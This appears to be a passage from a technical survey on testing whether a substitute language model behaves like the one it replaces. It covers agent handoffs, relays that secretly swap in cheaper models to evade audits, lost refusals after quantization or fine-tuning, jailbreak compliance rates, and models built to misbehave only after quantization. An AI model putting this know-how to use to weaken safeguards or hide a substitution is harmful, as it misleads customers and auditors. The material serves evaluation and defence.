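One remedy is to divide the total allowed drift among the expected replacements. A company that would accept five points of drift over five replacements would set each margin at one point. But each test would then need about 25 times as many questions as a test with a five-point margin.

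A company can compare each successor with the first model as well as with its immediate predecessor. Makers of generic drugs similarly test their product against the original brand instead of against another generic. The company may later decide that a newer model is good enough to become the reference, but it should make that decision openly instead of letting the reference change with every migration.

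The retired model may no longer exist when someone wants to compare it with its successor. While it is still available, the company can save many responses to each test prompt, along with the settings that produced them. Any later judge can then score the old and new responses together, so that a change in judge is not mistaken for a change in the model. But the saved responses cover only the prompts in the test set. If customers start using the product in a new way, nobody can find out how the original model would have responded.

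A retired model can still be tested on new prompts if its weights are kept. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that the campaign to restore GPT-4o was still active eight months after its retirement. OpenAI was due to withdraw the earliest developer version on October 23, 2026. A supporter had proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of retired models without the training data or methods. Anyone with suitable hardware could then run GPT-4o, but without ChatGPT's system prompt and sampling settings, its responses might still differ from the ones users remember.

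## A model changed in the middle of an agent's task

Casey and colleagues compared models one answer at a time, which suits a product that answers separate questions. An AI agent chooses an action, such as a web search or an edit to a file, reads the result and chooses the next action, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. Each action and result becomes part of the next prompt, so two models that start from the same prompt may soon be working from different ones. A company can also replace the model partway through a task, to save money or get past a hard step, and the new model continues from a record that another model wrote.

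### The distribution over whole runs

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) defines an agent's trace as its sequence of tool calls, with their arguments, followed by a final response. An agent has an output distribution over whole runs, just as a model has one over single responses. Let $a_t$ be the action at step $t$, $o_t$ the result that comes back, and $h_{t-1}$ the history, meaning the task and everything that has happened so far. The probability of a run under the reference is

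$$P(a_1,o_1,\dots,a_n,o_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(a_t\mid h_{t-1})\,E(o_t\mid h_{t-1},a_t)$$

Here $E$ describes the environment (the websites, files and other software), which stays the same when the model changes. If two models choose each action with the same probabilities after every possible history, their runs have the same distribution. But a test can cover only some histories, and its result can depend on which ones it covers.

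Suppose an agent handles refund requests in 20 steps. It first searches for the order, either by order number or by customer name. Searching by number opens the right order, but searching by name opens an older one, and the agent spends the other 19 steps on that older order. The reference model searches by name in 10% of runs and the substitute in 15%. After the first step, the two models behave identically.

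| First step | Other 19 steps | Runs on the wrong order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reference | 10 |
| Reference | Substitute | 10 |
| Substitute | Substitute | 15 |
| Substitute | Reference | 15 |

On the first prompt, the total variation distance between the models is only 0.05, but that choice determines everything the agent does afterwards. A tester who let the substitute continue the reference's runs would find no difference. If the reference continued the substitute's runs instead, the reference would seem to have got worse, although it had not changed.

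Real agents also diverge early without any change of model. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions at a temperature of 0.7. The ten runs contained between 2.3 and 4.2 different action sequences on average, depending on the model. With Llama 3.1 70B, runs diverged at the second step on 50.5% of questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most two points, because an early wrong action often commits the agent to a wrong answer. Greedy decoding does not prevent this divergence, because a tool may return a different result the second time (*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, 2026).

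### Continuing another model's sessions

*New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks that continue over several sessions. It used 150 sequences of shopping tasks, 270 of travel planning and 221 of web search. In the shopping tasks, the agent buys six compatible products, one per session, on a shared budget. The researchers tested three pairs of open-weight models, changing from one model to the other after about 25%, 50% or 75% of the sessions, and ran each condition once. They scored only the sessions after the change and compared them with the same sessions when a single model had worked from the start.

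The table gives the percentage of those later sessions that succeeded for one pair, Qwen3.5-27B and the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B.

| Earlier sessions | Later sessions | Shopping | Travel | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B | 27B | 62.1 | 51.8 | 15.9 |
| 27B | 4B | 47.5 | 26.1 | 12.3 |
| 4B | 4B | 12.9 | 14.4 | 9.4 |
| 4B | 27B | 28.7 | 28.5 | 13.8 |

If the 27B model is the reference, replacing it with the 4B model lowers the shopping score by 49 points when each model works alone, but by only 15 points when the 4B model takes over partway. The history mattered about twice as much as the model that continued it on shopping, and about equally in travel planning. On web search, using a different history changed the score by only two or three points, which could be chance in a single run.

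Across all model pairs and tasks, the change in the new model's score had a correlation of 0.93 with how much better or worse the previous model was. This figure is somewhat inflated because both quantities subtract the new model's own score, so any error in that score shifts both in the same direction.

A stronger model's history might help just because its earlier purchases were right. To control for this, Choi and colleagues kept only cases where the two histories had the same successes and failures in every earlier session. This left 45 of the 150 shopping sequences. The 27B model's loss shrank from 33.4 points to 14.5, and the 4B model's gain fell from 34.6 to 23.5. The correlation was still 0.91.

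Each model's behavior also shifted toward the other's. The 27B model's product searches averaged 8.2 words when it continued its own history and about 4.5 when it continued the 4B model's. The 4B model's searches went from 3.8 words to about 7.9 when it continued the 27B model's history. Such a shift can occur with little change in the score. When the 27B model took over from Gemma-4-31B on shopping, its score changed by only 2.1 points, but the length of its searches moved 88% of the way to Gemma's.

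Choi and colleagues caution that these shifts in behaviour do not establish what caused the changes in performance. Two histories with the same successes and failures can still differ. For example, two wrong purchases can leave different amounts in the budget.

Their experiment with summaries is closer to a causal test because it changed the text of the history but left the purchases in place. When the 4B model received summaries of the 27B model's sessions instead of the full record, its shopping score fell from 47.5% to 10.7%, slightly below what it achieved alone. The 27B model's better purchases were therefore not enough to help it, and something in the full record was responsible for the higher score. But a summary removes both useful facts and examples of how to search, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. When the 27B model received summaries of the 4B model's sessions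 instead of the full record, its score rose from 28.7% to 37.0%.

### Handoffs in coding and conversation

Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, found a similar pattern within single coding tasks. They ran 58,000 attempts at the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with automatic checks. They tested two pairs of models, Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger Sol. The new model received either the full transcript or only the files as the previous model had left them. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

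| | Stronger takes over, Claude | Stronger takes over, GPT | Weaker takes over, Claude | Weaker takes over, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model throughout | 60.7 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| Handoff with full transcript | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Handoff with files only | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |
| Stronger model throughout | 79.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 85.8 |

The scores for a single model differ between the two directions because Ganz and colleagues counted only tasks still unfinished at the handoff. Many easy tasks end before the handoff and so provide no evidence about it.

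The stronger model did worse when it continued from the weaker model's transcript, while the weaker model did better when it continued from the stronger model's. Handing Claude Haiku's full transcript to Claude Opus cost $1.61 per task. Starting again with Opus solved more tasks and cost $0.90, including Haiku's discarded work. These results may not apply to other kinds of tasks. When Sol took over from Luna with the full transcript, it recovered 96% of its advantage over Luna in a test on difficult web searches, compared with 36% on coding.

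A handoff can hurt an agent's performance even when the model stays the same. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted Qwen3.6-27B during coding tasks and had a new run of the same model finish them. With only the files, the new run solved 46.4% of cases and took a median of 99 recorded events (actions and tool results). With the full record of the earlier work, it solved 52.5% and took a median of 41. If a tester gave a substitute only the files and compared it with an uninterrupted reference, the tester would wrongly attribute the effect of the missing record to the substitute.

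Conversations without tools show smaller effects. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write all but the last turn of a conversation and another write the last. They tried every pairing of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks, and compared each result with the second model's result when it had written the earlier turns itself. Of the 72 switches, 16 had a significant effect on one benchmark and 18 on the other. Chance alone would produce about four on each.

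On the benchmark that adds formatting and wording rules at each turn, switching models changed scores by −8 to +13 points. The largest gain came when GPT-5-nano finished a conversation begun by Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model's tendency to gain or lose from continuing another model's conversation correlated only weakly between the benchmarks (about 0.2), so a tester would have to measure it on the customer's own kind of conversation.

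### Audits that ignore the history

A dishonest provider can use a handoff to hide a substitution. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) describes a relay that answers the first four turns of a conversation with the model the customer pays for and later turns with a cheaper one. The later turns cost more because the customer's software resends the whole conversation with each turn. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, the last four turns accounted for 79% of the input tokens.

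Tian trained a classifier to recognise which model wrote a reply and set it to flag about 5% of genuine replies. In conversations that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had conducted alone, the classifier identified 97% of its replies as not from Claude Sonnet 5.5. The share fell to 72% after DeepSeek took over from Sonnet. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the share fell from 87% to 54%.

The substitutes were imitating the style of the earlier turns. When Tian rewrote those turns in a third model's style, the substitute's replies shifted towards the third model instead.

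A long conversation history can also make it look as if an honest provider has substituted the model. Tian asked models for random numbers in long conversations, since some fingerprinting methods use such numbers to identify models, and compared the answers with those from fresh conversations. The test flagged the genuine Sonnet in 28% of long conversations and the genuine Gemma-3-27B in all of them. Gemma's most common random digit had changed from 3 to 7. The Hamming test from the audit of Llama endpoints, which also used references from fresh conversations, rejected each of the nine genuine models in 55% to 100% of repetitions.

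In Tian's remedy, LINEUP, the auditor sends the conversation so far to the official model four times at each turn, then ranks those four replies and the relay's by how closely each resembles the claimed model's writing. If the relay is using the claimed model, its reply will come last one time in five, so the probability of it coming last four turns in a row is 1 in 625. Over four turns, LINEUP detected 81% of substitutions with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%.

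The auditor has to collect the reference replies at about the same time as the relay's. In an earlier run with a gap of two to four days, LINEUP flagged 3 of 24 honest conversations. LINEUP is a difference test, but an equivalence test needs the same kind of reference. Tian tested only chat, and the tools never ran in the one trial that used an agent's instructions.

### Three comparisons and a control

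To find out whether a substitute is acceptable for agent work, a tester should test fresh starts, inherited histories and complete runs separately. In the fresh-start test, both models receive the same opening prompts. This takes little compute, but it covers only the first action.

To test how a substitute handles an inherited history, the tester has both models continue the same unfinished tasks from the reference's records. The reference's continuations are the control, showing what would have happened without a change of model. Both models must receive the history in the same form. If the substitute will work from a summary, the reference should continue from that summary too, so that the tester does not mistake the effect of lost information for the effect of changing models. Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying past conversations through a candidate model before a switch. For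 an agent, the tester also has to restore the files and software to their state at the handoff.

Complete runs, in which each model does the whole task alone, matter most to a customer who moves to a successor between tasks, while inherited histories matter for tasks already in progress. A model that passes one test may fail the other. With a margin of 20 points and no sampling error, Qwen3.5-4B would pass on shopping as a replacement partway through a task but fail by 29 points as a replacement from the start.

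### Counting tasks instead of steps

Agents produce a lot of data per task, which can make a small test look large. KC and Budathoki started with 75 tasks, interrupted them at 181 points and tried four kinds of handoff at each, which gave 724 runs per model. An unusually hard task lowers the results of every run derived from it, so the 724 runs provide far less information than 724 independent observations would. Ganz and colleagues correctly account for this by resampling whole tasks, with all the results from each task kept together, when they calculate confidence intervals for differences between handoff methods.

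Repeated runs of the same task still help measure the reference variation. Mehta estimates that evaluations with one run per task rank models wrongly 29.3% of the time. But ten runs of one task reveal little about other tasks.

In the refund example, suppose the tester gives each model 100 different requests and allows a margin of 5 percentage points for the difference in the share of steps spent on the wrong order. The true difference is exactly 5 points, so a valid equivalence test should pass the substitute at most 5% of the time. Each model produces 1,900 steps after the first. If the tester treats these steps as independent, the 90% confidence interval extends only about 1.8 points either side of the estimate, and the substitute passes about a third of the time.

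But the 19 steps in a run are either all on the right order or all on the wrong one, so there are only 100 independent observations per model. The correct interval is about plus or minus 7.7 points, which is too wide to fit inside the margin whatever the result.

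## Behaviour too rare for an ordinary sample to show

A tester who counts tasks correctly can still miss a behaviour that is too rare to appear in the sample. This matters most for safety. A company that replaces a model with a quantized or fine-tuned version needs to know whether the new version helps with harmful requests more often, including requests that the original almost always refuses. Studies of altered models mostly measure failures that occur in at least a few per cent of replies. Measuring much rarer failures requires either far more calls to the model or extra assumptions.

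### Refusals after quantization and fine-tuning

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit versions, using the same prompts and greedy decoding for both. One test used 400 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. The other used 562 harmful requests, each followed by the start of a compliant reply, to see whether the model would continue to comply. Another language model judged the replies. The table gives the change in the share that complied, in percentage points.

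| Model | Jailbreak prompts | Reply already begun |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −2.3 | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −10.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.8 | −1.6 |

Only the 6.2-point rise and the 10.3-point fall were significant after correction for multiple tests. The 4-bit Llama complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original (95% interval for the change: −14.0 to −6.2). It also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm. The 6.2-point rise, for Qwen2.5-3B, had an interval of 2.8 to 9.8 points. That rise was 19.4 points under Kaya's own labels, but with a wider interval of 6.0 to 33.4.

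When the reply had already begun, the other two models were equivalent to their originals within a margin of five points, according to the judge's labels. Kaya labelled too few replies by hand to confirm this. Kaya also tested 8-bit versions as a baseline. Their compliance rates did not change detectably, although the judge's label changed on 3% to 10% of prompts.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports much larger changes among 45 quantized versions of six models. In nine versions, a standard measure of text quality rose or fell by less than two points, while refusals of harmful requests dropped by 12 to 68 points. Seven of these nine were among the 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ. Four llama.cpp formats, from the 4-bit Q4_K_M to the 8-bit Q8_0, changed the judged refusal rate by less than three points in every model.

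The two studies seem to disagree about Llama-3.2-3B compressed with GPTQ. Kadadekar's copy refused harmful requests 20.9 percentage points less often than the original, while Kaya's complied with jailbreak prompts 5.2 points less often. The studies used different prompts and different compressed files, and Kaya has evidence that the exact file matters. Random errors as large as the 4-bit rounding errors changed compliance by close to zero on average. When Kaya scaled the actual rounding errors from half to twice their size, their effect on compliance changed nearly in proportion. Two 4-bit copies of the same model can therefore behave differently because their rounding errors differ.

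Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B succeeded more often after training on school mathematics, film reviews or code. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) cites a drop in safety of up to 25% after training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews several similar findings. A developer who fine-tunes a model for customer service therefore can't assume the model's refusals are unchanged.

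### How many calls a rare failure takes

A margin of five percentage points is too wide for a failure that occurs in one of every 10,000 calls to the original model. A substitute could fail this way 500 times as often, in 5% of calls, and still be within the margin.

Suppose that a model fails at a rate $r$. The probability of seeing no failure in $n$ independent calls is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

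$$(1-r)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

To bound the failure rate at 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 calls with no failures, or about 47,000 with one. The drops of 12 to 68 points that Kadadekar reports are all multiples of 1/220, so that test probably used 220 prompts. Even with no failures on 220 prompts, the failure rate could be as high as 1.4%. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that a sample that almost always contains no failures cannot distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

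Comparing two models takes more data than bounding the rate of one. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, the number of calls to each model is

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,\big[r_1(1-r_1)+r_2(1-r_2)\big]}{(r_2-r_1)^2}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the failure rates of the reference and the substitute.

| Failure rate of the reference | Calls without a failure to bound it | Calls to each model to detect a doubling |
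|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 18,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 185,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 18.5 million |

At 185,000 calls to each model, the tester expects about 19 failures from the reference and 37 from the substitute. A non-inferiority test requires a similar number of calls. If both models really fail once in 10,000 calls, showing that the substitute's failure rate is less than twice that takes about 124,000 calls to each.

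These figures assume that every call uses a fresh prompt from the customer's prompt distribution. Calling 300 prompts a hundred times each also makes 30,000 calls, but gives little information about other prompts. The figures also assume a perfect judge. If the model fails once in 10,000 calls and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, a sample of 30,000 will contain about three real failures and 30 false alarms, so someone has to check every flagged reply.

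A small total variation distance between two models' whole responses does little to rule out a large relative increase in a rare failure. Suppose a failure becomes ten times as common, rising from 1 in 10,000 calls to 10 in 10,000. Its probability increases by only 0.0009, so the distance between the models can still be below 0.001. A service that handles a million calls a day would go from 100 failures a day to 1,000. To guarantee that the rate of a failure this rare no more than doubles, the distance would have to be at most 0.0001.

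### Targeted prompts

A tester can make fewer calls by concentrating on the prompts most likely to cause a failure. Suppose every failure comes from a kind of prompt that makes up 1% of traffic. If 300 calls with those prompts produce no failures, that bounds their failure rate at 1 in 100, and therefore the overall rate at 1 in 10,000. This takes a hundredth of the calls an ordinary sample would need for the same bound, but it relies on knowing how common such prompts are and on the other 99% of traffic never causing a failure.

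Risky prompts can be hard to identify. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword each of 309 harmful questions 25 times without trying to defeat any safeguards. For the model Phi-4, one rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Automated searches can also miss risky prompts. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), one search method often finds no triggering prompt for the rarest outputs and then estimates their probability as zero.

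Repeating each prompt reveals another kind of rare failure. Angell and colleagues asked five models 313 harmful questions, each once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at temperature 1. The table gives the share of questions that produced at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer (%) | 10,000 sampled answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
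| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored the same on one greedy answer but differed by ten points after repeated sampling. Some of the answers flagged as harmful may be the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the questions even if the model never gave a harmful one. Olmo's score of 17.9% suggests that the judge's error rate was lower than one in 10,000, at least on Olmo's answers.

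### Importance weighting

Importance weighting makes rare failures common and then corrects for having done so. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. They sample from the altered model and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely it is under the original:

$$\hat r=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

Here $p(y_i)$ and $q(y_i)$ are the probabilities of answer $y_i$ under the original and altered models, $h(y_i)$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and $k$ is the number of samples. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 calls and the altered model once in ten. About 50 of 500 samples from the altered model will be harmful. If the alteration multiplied the probability of every harmful answer by the same factor, each has a weight $p(y_i)/q(y_i)$ of 0.001. The estimate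 is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. In 500 calls to the original model, the tester would probably see no harmful answers.

The altered model must be able to produce every harmful answer the original can, and in practice often enough to appear in the sample. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes what happens otherwise. Suppose the original also fails in a second way once in 10,000 calls, but the altered model does so only once in a million. A sample of 500 will almost certainly miss this failure, and the estimate will be half the true rate. If the failure appears even once, its weight of 100 will raise the estimate to 20%.

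Angell and colleagues report that they can estimate failure rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than direct counting requires. Their check is weak near that rate because they compared the estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples per question, which would contain only one failure on average, and left out questions on which those samples contained none. The evidence is better for failures that happen several times in a thousand.

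Comparing a substitute with its reference would require an estimate for each model. An altered copy of the reference may never produce a failure that is new to the substitute, so the tester should build a separate altered copy of the substitute. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no altered copy. It samples from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort towards unfinished answers that the model's internal state suggests may turn out harmful. Both approaches require access to the model's weights.

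### Forecasts from the most failure-prone prompts

The methods above estimate failures on prompts that the tester already has. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce the failure. They estimate this probability $p$ for each test prompt and convert it to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. They then fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed each one. Extending the line predicts the highest score in the larger set.

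For example, suppose that the riskiest prompt in 100 fails with probability 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If the line continues, each further tenfold increase in prompts will shrink the exponent by another third, so the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will fail about 0.2% of the time and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts requesting information about dangerous substances to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 such prompts. Their forecast of the worst prompt's probability of producing the behaviour was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Such forecasts can warn that some prompt will probably make a model fail, but comparing two of them can't show whether a substitute's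 worst case is twice as bad as the reference's.

The method assumes that the line stays straight and that the test prompts include the kinds that will cause the worst failures in use. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested it on real user prompts marked as toxic and measured risk as the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. But on four of five scores calculated from a larger set of conversations, such as reply length, it was too high on average at the paper's default sample sizes, so a fixed safety allowance would not correct the forecast.

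Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that there can be an arbitrarily large gap in the worst case even when the KL divergence between the risk scores of test prompts and deployment prompts is very small. In their construction, the extra risk comes from two prompts in every $N$, where $N$ is the number of prompts in deployment. If $N$ is a million, a test set of 1,000 would contain none of the riskier prompts about 99.8% of the time. They propose fine-tuning the model so that its failures follow the line more closely, but the fine-tuned model would be another substitute to test.

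Angell and colleagues report accurate forecasts of the worst case on unseen prompts, but their test was easier. They randomly divided rewordings of the same questions into a test set and a deployment set, so most of the unseen prompts were rewordings of questions in the test set. The deployment set was also only 2.3 times as large as the test set.

### What knowledge of the model can add

In theory, two models can differ in ways that no feasible set of queries would reveal. One reply is that testers often have more evidence than the outputs, because they know how the substitute was made or can inspect its weights.

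The case for equivalence on rare behaviour is strongest when the method used to construct the substitute comes with a proof. A correct implementation of speculative decoding preserves the probability of every response, including rare failures that nobody has observed. A weaker guarantee would also help. If no response were more than twice as likely under the substitute as under the reference, no failure could become more than twice as common. But small differences between tokens compound over a whole response. If each token could be up to 1% more likely than under the reference, a response of 70 tokens could be twice as likely. The limit also has to hold for every possible response, so measuring the ratio on sample texts cannot establish it.

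Ordinary quantization has no such guarantee, and the number of bits is poor evidence about safety. Kaya added half of the 4-bit rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B. This barely changed the probabilities the model gave to harmless text, but it lowered the model's compliance rate on jailbreak prompts by 5.8 percentage points. Kaya also cites work in which attackers prepared a model to behave well at full precision and misbehave only after quantization. A customer who knows that a supplier only rounded the weights therefore still has to trust whoever made the original model.

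Inspecting a model's internals has not yet replaced testing its behaviour. Earlier research identified a direction in a model's activations that is closely linked to refusal. Kadadekar found that this direction stayed almost the same in every quantized version examined, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Kaya found that quantization moved activations along this direction as expected, but also moved them similarly in versions whose behaviour had not changed. *DataShield* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmless data still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones internally, but complied with more of the harmful ones. A substitute could therefore pass a test of whether it distinguishes harmful prompts internally and still comply with more of them than the original model.

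Access to the weights still helps, because importance weighting depends on it and can considerably reduce the number of samples needed. Knowledge of the training data can also suggest which prompts to target. A customer who has neither, and whose supplier offers no proof, would need about 185,000 calls to each model for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 failure in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.
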